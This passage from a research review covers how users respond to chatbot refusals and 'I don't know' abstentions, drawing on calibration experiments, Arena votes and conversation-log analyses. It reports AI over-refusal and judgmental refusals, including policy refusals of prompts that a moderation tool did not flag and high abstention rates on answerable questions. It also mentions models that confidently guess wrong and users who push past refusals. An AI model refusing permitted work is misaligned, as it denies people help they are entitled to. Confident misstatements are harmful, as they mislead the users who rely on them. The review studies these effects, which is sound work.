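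Models seldom used partial compliance by default. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found it less common than other ways of holding back, whether or not the prompt stated a harmful motive. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals more than the other models did. All nine are now old, but Li and colleagues tested 16 mostly newer models in 2026. They found that 39% of refusals gave a substantive alternative and 55% offered to help with something else. Since 90% of the refusals were also explicit, these replies are closer to redirection than to partial compliance.

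### What a refusal implies about the user

A policy refusal can also imply a judgment of the person who asked. Li and colleagues draw on research into how people justify saying no. A person who says they are unable to help takes responsibility for the refusal. Someone who cites a rule assigns that responsibility to an outside authority, and someone who calls the request wrong assigns it to the requester.

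Li and colleagues gave the 16 models 200 harmful prompts and classified the reasons in the refusals.

| Reason | Example | Who bears the blame | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Unclear | 23% |
| Lack of capacity | "I don't have emotions or personal desires." | The system | 1% |
| The system's rules | "It goes against my programming." | Its developer | 6% |
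| The wrongness of the request | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | The user | 70% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4%. Apologies may not soften refusals much, though. Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* and found that they tend to raise the interpersonal stakes despite opening with an apology.

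A sympathetic refusal can still sound accusatory. Asked how to injure someone with a knife, one model recommended seeing a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such replies treat the request as a sign of illness. They are more worried about requests involving suicide and self-harm, where around 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, even though clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude.

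A moral reason probably suits someone who asked for help with fraud. It is more of a problem when the system misreads an innocent question, because the user gets a reprimand instead of an answer. This might explain why, in Zheng and colleagues' study, an explained refusal scored 1.5 points higher than a direct one for transparency but only 0.4 points lower for how disturbed people felt. Neither Zheng's team nor Li's tested this explanation, and Li's team studied only the models' replies, not people's reactions to them.

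*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Survey participants read accounts of refusals and rated their effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' average rating was 3.64 and professionals' was 4.07. Both groups together rated the long-term effect (4.07) as better than the short-term one (3.49). The samples are small, and the participants were estimating effects rather than reporting measured ones. Still, the gap between short-term and long-term ratings suggests that people asked right after a refusal could rate it as more harmful than they would later.

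Little of this applies to knowledge abstentions. When a system says "I found conflicting information", it puts the responsibility on itself or its sources, so the user has less reason to feel insulted and more reason to wonder whether the system is competent.

### Partial answers, other sources and clarifying questions

Besides giving a reason, an abstention can help the user find the answer while still admitting that the system doesn't know it. If a system doesn't have Maria Keller's number, it could say what it does know ("She works at the city library, but I don't have her number"), name a source ("The library's front desk may be able to reach her") or ask a question ("Which Maria Keller do you mean?").

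Researchers have studied refusals based on rules more than abstentions caused by a system's limitations. von Recum and colleagues point out that existing classifications and test sets often cover only what a system should not answer and leave out what it cannot. There is less evidence that adding suggestions helps when a system lacks the knowledge to answer. Participants in Wester and colleagues' study of technical limitations liked the diverting style, which offers some support for pointing users elsewhere. Some users of AVA, the system for development research, also responded well to abstentions with suggestions, but interviews can't show how much the suggestions helped.

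*Is That Clear?* found that clarifying questions could make users more willing to accept a flawed answer. A clarifying question is useful if the system could answer once it knew which Maria Keller the user meant. If it has no number for any of them, the question only delays the "I don't know" and makes the system look more knowledgeable in the meantime.

A referral also has to suit the user's needs to be useful. Zheng and colleagues' participants were no more satisfied with redirection than with an explained refusal, perhaps because the related information didn't answer their question. Tang and colleagues treat the referral as a separate stage from the refusal message, and the people they interviewed wanted resources that fitted their situation. The same presumably applies when the AI doesn't know the answer, so that referring someone to a library's front desk, for example, is more useful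 than advising them to search the web.

The wording of the admission may matter too. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges led more people to blame the system's limitations than impersonal hedges did. By analogy, "No public directory lists a number for her" might hurt perceived competence less than "I don't know her number", because it attributes the missing answer to the available sources rather than to the system. If the system had really checked the directories, this wording would also save the user from searching them.

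## Do users judge and decide better when a system shows what it does not know?

Most people in the experiments on abstention never found out which answers were right. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues, for example, judged a system's answers no differently when it sometimes abstained, but they had no way to check them. A sign of uncertainty is useful only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones, and users can learn whether it does only by finding out which answers were right. Several experiments have let users do this, but most of them used hedges or confidence scores, so they are only indirect evidence about "I don't know".

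### A game with points to win and lose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people play a quiz about obscure capital cities with an AI called Marvin. Each answer came with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, such as "I'm sure" or "I'm not certain, but maybe". Players won a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up later. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would earn zero points, the same as always looking them up.

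The game lasted 50 rounds, with feedback after each. The researchers recruited 25 people for each of three versions. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded sure of every right answer and unsure of every wrong one. In the overconfident version, it also sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. In the underconfident version, it sounded unsure of five right answers during those rounds. Marvin was calibrated for the last 30 rounds in all three versions.

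Players of the calibrated version made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. But they had started at 94% and 7%, so they already understood the phrases and had little left to learn from feedback.

| Version | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
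| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Underconfidence caused more mistakes at first, but players recovered completely once it stopped, which they did not do after overconfidence. Over the last 30 rounds, the difference between 86% and 98% is about 3.6 extra mistakes per player, for a loss of one point each. The scoring doesn't explain why overconfidence had the more lasting effect, because looking up a right answer also leaves a player one point worse off than the best choice. Players may feel worse about losing a point than about failing to win one.

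Every hedged answer was wrong, yet players of the overconfident version also relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in a game without feedback. They may have concluded that Marvin's wording meant little, whether confident or hedged. The groups were small, though, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which makes players look more skilful than they were.

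In the game without feedback, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. So a system that never hedges sounds confident even when it is wrong.

Abstentions would have made this game much easier if Marvin could have identified the 25 questions it was going to get wrong. If it had declined those, a player could have relied on every answer and scored the maximum of 25 points without interpreting any hedges.

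### How long does distrust last?

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used money instead of points. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

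One group saw reliable confidence scores throughout. A second group saw ten answers with reliable scores, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70 to 100%, and then 45 more answers with reliable scores. After the five errors, the second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the first group. It also made correct judgments less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%.

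The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows what happened afterwards, with earnings counted from the 19th question.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
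| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five or more errors, people's judgments recovered over time, but their bets hardly changed. In the group that saw five errors, judgments after question 40 were nearly as good as in the group that saw none, but bets were still 1.5 cents lower. Wins and losses were equal in size, so anyone who was right 90% of the time would have earned the most by betting the full 10 cents. The lasting harm was therefore mostly that people bet too cautiously, though some caution was reasonable because nobody had told them that the period of errors was over.

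Confident errors on one subject also reduced users' trust on another. When the confident errors were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other. Users might therefore trust a chatbot somewhat less on history after it invents a phone number.

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that underconfidence harms trust less than overconfidence does, as in the quiz about capitals. But it reduced users' earnings almost as much. People earned 4.2 cents per question after seeing five correct answers given with low confidence, 4.0 cents after five confident errors, and 5.2 cents after neither. Hedging on correct answers may therefore leave users worse off even if they still trust the system.

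### Learning to correct for overconfidence

Both games suggest that users recover slowly from overconfidence, but *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people can learn to allow for it. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, judged whether the AI was right, and got feedback. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

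| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who dealt with an overconfident AI ended up judging it as well as people whose AI was well calibrated. Judging the AI was much harder when its confidence was reversed, and 44% of participants in that group never got clearly above chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

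The results probably differ from those of the earlier games because of what participants could learn about each system. Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI consistently overstated its confidence but was still more confident when it was right, so participants could do well by believing it only when its confidence was above about 75%. Marvin used the same expressions of certainty for right and wrong answers and then stopped making confident errors, so participants had no such rule to learn. Users can apparently correct for a system that is always overconfident, but they can respond to an occasional confident error only by trusting the system less.

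These participants learned the truth immediately after every answer, which rarely happens to chatbot users. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

### One answer, and then the truth

A much larger experiment seems at first to show that signs of uncertainty hardly matter once people have feedback. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot reply. The reply explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. Some replies had no indicator of reliability. Others had a confidence label, a more prominent label in its own speech bubble, a percentage, icons for the sources, or icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the chatbot before and after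 learning whether the reply was right.

Before learning whether a reply was correct, participants rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when they saw high confidence and 3.62 when they saw low confidence. Their ratings of correct and incorrect replies differed by almost exactly the same amount. So the confidence indicator affected their judgments about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the reply was right.

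The type of indicator also slightly affected participants' trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it, but these effects disappeared once participants knew whether the reply was right. Correctness then accounted for about 49% of the variation in trust, up from 0.2% before.

Indicators may still be useful to a patient who has to decide whether to take a drug before knowing if the dose is wrong. People who already know it is wrong don't need them. The comparison also averaged across high and low confidence and across right and wrong replies, so it could not show whether a warning helps when the reply is wrong.

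Players of the repeated games learned from feedback whether the current answer was right and how far to trust the system's confidence in the next one. Warren and colleagues' participants couldn't learn the latter from one reply. That is why past signals could affect later decisions in the games, while in their experiment the effect ended with the single answer.

Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further after high-confidence replies than after low-confidence ones, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41, averaged over right and wrong replies. They suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly because the indicator raised their expectations, which fits the results of the betting game. One of the eight people they interviewed separately said of confident errors, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." But high confidence also led to more favourable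 ratings at first, so part of the larger fall may only have reversed that initial gain.

Everyday users fall somewhere between these experiments, since they get feedback on some answers but not others. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% sometimes checked a chatbot's answers, but only 14 people always did. Another interviewee thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. If many users think this way, they will check confident answers least and miss the errors they would learn the most from. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, people who could pay to check a human adviser made the same mistake.

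### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

Better judgments of a system matter mainly if they lead to better decisions. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points because people had been relying on many wrong answers. An abstention goes further by removing the wrong answer. The five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, with 3,132 participants, give an idea of how much this could improve decisions.

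Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Only some had access to an AI's advice. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong.

In one of the first experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the experiments, accuracy without payment fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the AI. The AI therefore both filled gaps with bad guesses and led people to give up right answers they would otherwise have found. In the experiments that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

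Studies 2, 3 and 4 also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". They saw these rules once in Study 2 and with every question in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
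|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often when they had the choice, and their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points. But they were still much less accurate than people without AI, and they rarely said "I don't know". In Study 3, the paid group with AI answered about 76% of the questions wrong. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. They would have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" to every question.

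Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately selected questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, so these figures do not show that AI advice makes people less accurate in general. Some stronger models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. If an adviser is usually right, it is sensible for people to say "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people would stop saying it to the same extent with a reliable AI.

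The results show how much harm an AI can do by answering when it should have abstained, but only if people who see an abstention behave like people who have no AI. Computer simulations of abstaining systems usually rely on this assumption too. Two experiments have tested it, with different results.

### What to show when a system hands over the decision

In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, 198 participants each judged 80 photographs that the AI had left to them, some of which showed only a few distant shapes. Four messages, each shown with 20 of the photographs, varied in whether they mentioned that the AI had deferred and whether they gave its prediction. The table shows how often participants were right. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from averages in the paper.

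| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| People learned that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| People did not learn this | 58.4% | about 56% |

Bondi and colleagues think that being told the AI had deferred may have led people to expect a difficult picture and look harder, but the researchers didn't record how long people looked. Accuracy was 3.5 points higher with this message alone than with no message, so an abstention can be better than no AI at all, at least when the case really is difficult.

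Showing the prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs. When the AI was right, people usually were too, so seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When the AI was wrong, people were guessing, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. On these figures, showing the prediction would help if the AI were right more than about 63% of the time.

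The researchers had chosen equal numbers of photographs that the AI got right and wrong, which fixed its accuracy at 50%. Across all the photographs it deferred, the AI was right 57.7% of the time. Handing over the decision therefore probably gained 4 or 5 percentage points rather than the 12 the experiment suggests. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same messages would work best for other tasks or for people with other levels of expertise.

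Clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues left more conditions untreated when the AI abstained on them than when they worked without AI. They also found the cases slightly harder. The increase in untreated conditions was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and only 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people that an abstention isn't a "no", but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two groups' increases was significant.

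Tiredness or haste could also explain the increase, because every clinician did the three cases without AI first. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either abstentions or wrong predictions in the later cases, so comparing those two groups is safer. Both groups left almost the same share of conditions untreated, which suggests that abstaining made little difference to missed treatments.

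### What does an abstention cost?

An abstention also has a cost when the system would have been right. Whether it is worth paying depends on how often the system would have been right and on what users can do without it. Suppose that users are right with probability *u* after an abstention, *r* after right advice and *w* after wrong advice. Abstaining then leads to more right decisions if the chance that the advice is right is below

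(*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

For the phrase-labelling software of Papenmeier and colleagues, this threshold is about 79%, so it should have abstained unless it was fairly sure.

The film questions give a very different result. Without payment, people in Study 3 were right 28% of the time without AI and 11% with wrong advice. The experiments didn't include right advice, but suppose it would have led 95% of people to the right answer and the rest to a wrong one. The threshold is then only about 20%, so even a rather poor adviser would increase the number of right answers, because people knew so few themselves. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, as under the payment rule, the threshold rises to about 39%, because people without AI could avoid many errors by saying "I don't know".

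Abstaining is therefore least harmful to users who can work out the answer or look it up, and most harmful to those who have no other way to get it. A doctor with a textbook and a patient without one might need different abstention thresholds for the same question.

How much users lose when a system withholds answers also depends on how well it identifies its wrong ones. In the experiment with clinicians, the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so that only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Real systems are less accurate at choosing what to withhold. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that asking models for their confidence gave poor estimates, and that training them on about a thousand graded answers worked better. In one test of this kind of training on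 six older models, the confidence estimate was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 72% of the time.

That is still a modest ability. Suppose a system with such an estimate would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it declines the 25 it is least confident about. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the system would lose about 12 right answers to avoid about 13 wrong ones. Declining those questions is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a right one does good. The imaginary System B also declined 25 questions but lost only 5 right answers and avoided 20 wrong ones.

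Users might make up for some of the lost answers by paying more attention to the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld sound financial advice on two decisions, so abstaining could only deprive people of useful help there. Yet an exploratory analysis suggests that participants who rated their financial skills highly, and who became more willing to follow the AI, accepted more of the later advice that would improve their decisions, and so decided better. Less confident participants showed no such benefit.

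## Do users vote against systems that refuse, or leave them?

In laboratory studies, people rate an AI's replies at a researcher's request, usually to questions they didn't choose. Votes on a public website and logs of real conversations show how people react when they ask their own questions. In both, people react worse to refusals than to answers. But many of the refusals were due to policy, not a lack of knowledge, so they are weaker evidence of how people react to "I don't know".

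### Votes between two replies

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model's labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the replies set aside for testing.

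Pasch's "ethical refusals" are policy refusals. "Technical refusals" cite missing information or a missing ability, as when a model asked for the current gold price replies that it has no access to real-time data. Of the replies users voted on, these are the closest to knowledge abstentions, though some of the models lacked a tool rather than a fact. Replies with a disclaimer are much like hedges, because they mention a limit or a concern but still attempt an answer.

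| Kind of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Policy refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

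Users voted for technical refusals twice as often as for policy refusals, but less than half as often as for ordinary answers. After controlling for the model, the type of reply it was up against, and the length and relevance of both replies, Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, a policy refusal by 37 and a technical disclaimer by 10. At that rate, a model that gave technical refusals to one prompt in ten would lose about 2 points from its overall win rate.

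Pasch suggests that users accept a technical limit as a fact about the system but can feel judged by a policy refusal. That is plausible, though votes show only which reply users preferred, not how capable they thought the system was.

The side-by-side format also puts abstentions at a disadvantage. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues saw one reply at a time, but an Arena voter who reads "I don't know" often sees another model's answer next to it. Admitting ignorance looks worst when a question seems answerable, and the other answer makes it seem so. But that answer may be invented, since a model without live data can still make up a gold price. The votes don't record which answers were right, so they can't show how often users chose a hallucination over an honest abstention.

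Tailoring a technical refusal to the question seems to help slightly. Technical refusals whose meaning was one standard deviation closer to the prompt's had a win rate 2.5 points higher. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals, but greater length was associated with a 9-point gain for policy refusals. This may be because a longer policy refusal can give reasons and alternatives, while there is less to add to "I don't have that information".

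Many of the policy refusals may have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores how risky a text is, did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to them. But users also rarely preferred refusals of flagged prompts, which won 11% of their comparisons, compared with 7% for refusals of unflagged prompts.

### AI judges forgive policy refusals more than ignorance

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare replies. In a companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. GPT-4o chose policy refusals 31% of the time and Llama 27%, compared with 8% for users.

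The AI judges rarely declared ties, which explains part of that difference. The table therefore leaves ties out and shows wins as a share of comparisons with a winner, calculated from Pasch's rounded figures.

| Kind of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
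| Policy refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges, GPT-4o and Llama, penalised policy refusals much less than users did, but they penalised technical refusals at least as much. In Pasch's regressions, the penalty for a technical refusal was 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Pasch thinks the judges favour policy refusals because their developers trained them to prioritise safety, though the study didn't test this. Replacing human voters with these judges would have done little to help a model that admits it doesn't know. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

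### Measuring whether users go on

Votes don't show whether a user gives up. Conversation logs do, but simply comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer would be misleading, because the two groups asked for different things. People who make risky requests tend to stop early whatever the reply. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap was only 3 points among similar prompts.

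Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way to make that comparison without running an experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. If chance alone decides who meets the refusal, any difference in what users do next is its effect. The method has six steps:

1. Take conversations from a log and keep those whose first message has a risk score above a low threshold, since most refusals occur there.
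2. Have a language model label the first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user sent another message.
4. Describe each prompt by its risk score and by an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings.
5. From these descriptions, estimate how likely the model was to refuse each prompt and how likely the user was to continue after an answer.
6. Compare what users did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer, then correct the result for errors in that prediction.

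Written as a formula, the effect of a refusal is

(1/*N*) × [ Σ over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − Σ over answered conversations of (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*) ].

*N* is the number of refused conversations, and *Y* is 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. *m* is the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer, and *e* is the predicted chance of a refusal. The second sum is the correction, which gives the most weight to answered prompts that the model would usually refuse.

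Kireyev works through the calculation for one real prompt. Ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo began with the same request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. In one of the refused conversations, the predicted chance of the user continuing after an answer was 0.293, but the user stopped, which adds −0.293 to the total. The user who got the episode also stopped, despite a predicted chance of 0.371. With a refusal chance of 0.497, this adds about +0.37. The amount is positive because, if people stop even when they get what they asked for, refusals explain less of the stopping. Over all 36,410 conversations with this model, the estimated effect of refusal on the chance of continuing was −13.4 points.

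### What refusals cost

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations. Thirteen combinations of model and conversation set had enough data for a precise estimate, and in seven of them a refusal clearly made users less likely to write again.

| Model and conversations | Change in the chance of another message (points) | 95% confidence interval | Relative fall |
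|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 51% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023), risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 40% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024), risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 29% |

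The effects look larger when expressed as relative falls, which come from Kireyev's checks for labelling errors. Most of these users would have stopped after one reply anyway, but a refusal stopped between a quarter and a half of those who would have continued.

The six unclear results don't all mean that refusals were harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini the estimate was −0.2 points, with a narrow interval, but Kireyev's figures imply that only 1 or 2% of its users would have written again even after an answer, so a refusal could hardly lower that rate. For GPT-3.5-turbo the estimate was +8.2 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. The other four results were for GPT-4o-mini in two sets of conversations, Koala-13b, and a version of Llama without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

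Few of the users who stayed after a refusal seemed content, judging by what they wrote. Across the 13 combinations, about 58% of their non-blank messages tried the same request again, and another 20% used tricks or pressure to get around the refusal. Only 10% moved to a new topic. Complaints made up 8%, compared with 1% after an answer. Among GPT-3.5-turbo's users, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank, which made the model try again and often produced what it had just refused. Counting all these messages as continued use understates users' dissatisfaction with refusals.

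The penalty for refusing also depends on who is using the system. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic but 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts. Among the three GPT-4 versions, the penalty seems to have fallen with each release, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure.

### How far the logs apply to "I don't know"

The method works only if the prompt descriptions capture everything that affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. If they miss a sign that someone is attempting a jailbreak, for example, the estimate could be biased. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal, but a weaker one could do so in the others. Six of the seven clear effects also held when a different model labelled the refusals. The exception was Vicuna-13b,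 where the estimate shrank to −1.8 points and could be due to chance.

The larger problem for knowledge abstentions is that Kireyev analyzes only prompts with some sign of risk. The definition of a refusal includes replies that cite a lack of ability, but most refusals of such prompts are probably policy refusals. Someone who wants a violent story may react very differently to not getting it than someone who wants a phone number. The models date from 2023 to mid-2025, and the logs come from free research websites that attract enthusiasts and testers.

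Whether a user sends another message is also a poor measure of loyalty. A user who stops after a refusal may return the next day, and Kireyev says that the method does not measure lost accounts. If the system abstains because it lacks knowledge and names a better source, the user may even be right to stop.

Researchers could adapt the method to ordinary factual questions, since an unsure model may answer a question once and decline it the next time. Kireyev suggests using it to study other features of replies, including hedging. Such a study would be more useful if it also recorded whether the answers were true and whether users came back.

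### Would users desert a chatbot that often said "I don't know"?

There is no direct evidence that users would leave, so the claim rests on an argument about incentives. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In a reply published in The Conversation the same month, *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow*, Wei Xing argued that an honest ChatGPT would have to say "I don't know" very often, and that users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon it. Xing added that estimating uncertainty would make each reply more expensive, and that companies would keep building systems that guess because consumer products dominate the industry.

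Xing suggested that ChatGPT might have to decline 30% of questions. Some commercial models already decline more than that in tests. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models questions about Arctic science. Even when the correct answer was among the options, Claude models abstained 36 to 49% of the time and OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra 63%, while OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. But few people ask a chatbot about Arctic science, and many want help with writing or code, where "I don't know" seldom comes up. A typical user of a careful system would probably see it much less than 30% of the time.

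The evidence that users would leave is weaker than the evidence that they would be annoyed. Xing gives the example of an air-quality project in which people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. If Pasch's estimate for technical refusals held for a model that gave them 30% of the time, its win rate would fall from 36% to roughly 30%. The model could drop several places in a close ranking, but a fall of that size would hardly mean that users were leaving in large numbers. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people's overall opinion of a system did not clearly fall even when it abstained on 22% of questions.

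Kireyev cites one study that comes closer to showing whether users leave, by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues (2020), who examined conversations with a bank's chatbot. In about 45% of the cases where customers abandoned the chatbot long term, it had failed to make progress only once beforehand. In 90%, it had failed three times or fewer. This suggests that some users have little patience, but the figures cover only customers who left. If many others met the same failures and stayed, the risk of losing a customer after a single failure could be small.

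Other users welcome the admission. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don’t know'* reported on a popular post from August 2025 whose author was delighted that GPT-5 had admitted it didn't know something and couldn't reliably find out. One user's reaction proves little, and people may enjoy such admissions less as they become familiar.

Xing's argument also assumes that users have a rival they would prefer, which research on policy refusals gives some reason to doubt. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect market shares. The proprietary models refused more often than the open ones but kept larger shares because their replies were better, although strict moderation did help weaker open models compete for risky prompts. By analogy, users of a good chatbot that abstains might take the questions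 it declines to another chatbot and come back for the rest. A University of Maryland (2026) summary of research on AI assistants likewise describes the market as far less zero-sum than people assume. The analogy is limited, though, because people know roughly which requests a chatbot will refuse but can't easily predict what it won't know.

Whether estimating confidence takes a lot of computation depends on the method. Generating and comparing several answers does, but a model trained to estimate its own confidence, as in the study by Kapoor and colleagues, doesn't need to produce several answers to every question.

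The main weakness of Xing's argument is that it counts the users who leave over "I don't know" but not those who leave over a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being wrong and users discover one error in five. If correct answers and unnoticed errors drive nobody away, guessing can lose a user only in the 10% of cases where the user discovers an error. Guessing then keeps more users unless they are at least ten times as likely to leave over a discovered error as over an abstention. If they discover four errors in five, the ratio falls to 2.5. The argument is therefore strongest for casual questions whose answers nobody checks. It is weaker when users discover errors, since repeated confident errors did lasting harm to users' trust in the system in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game.

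### Buyers who pay for reliability

Lawyers, doctors and businesses are more likely to discover errors and have more to lose from them. An opposing lawyer may look up every case in a court filing, and a wrong dose can hurt a patient. Xing accepts that where mistakes are expensive, it makes economic sense to pay for a system that recognises its own uncertainty. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* goes further and argues that ChatGPT would be far more valuable to everyone if it either told the truth or admitted that it didn't know.

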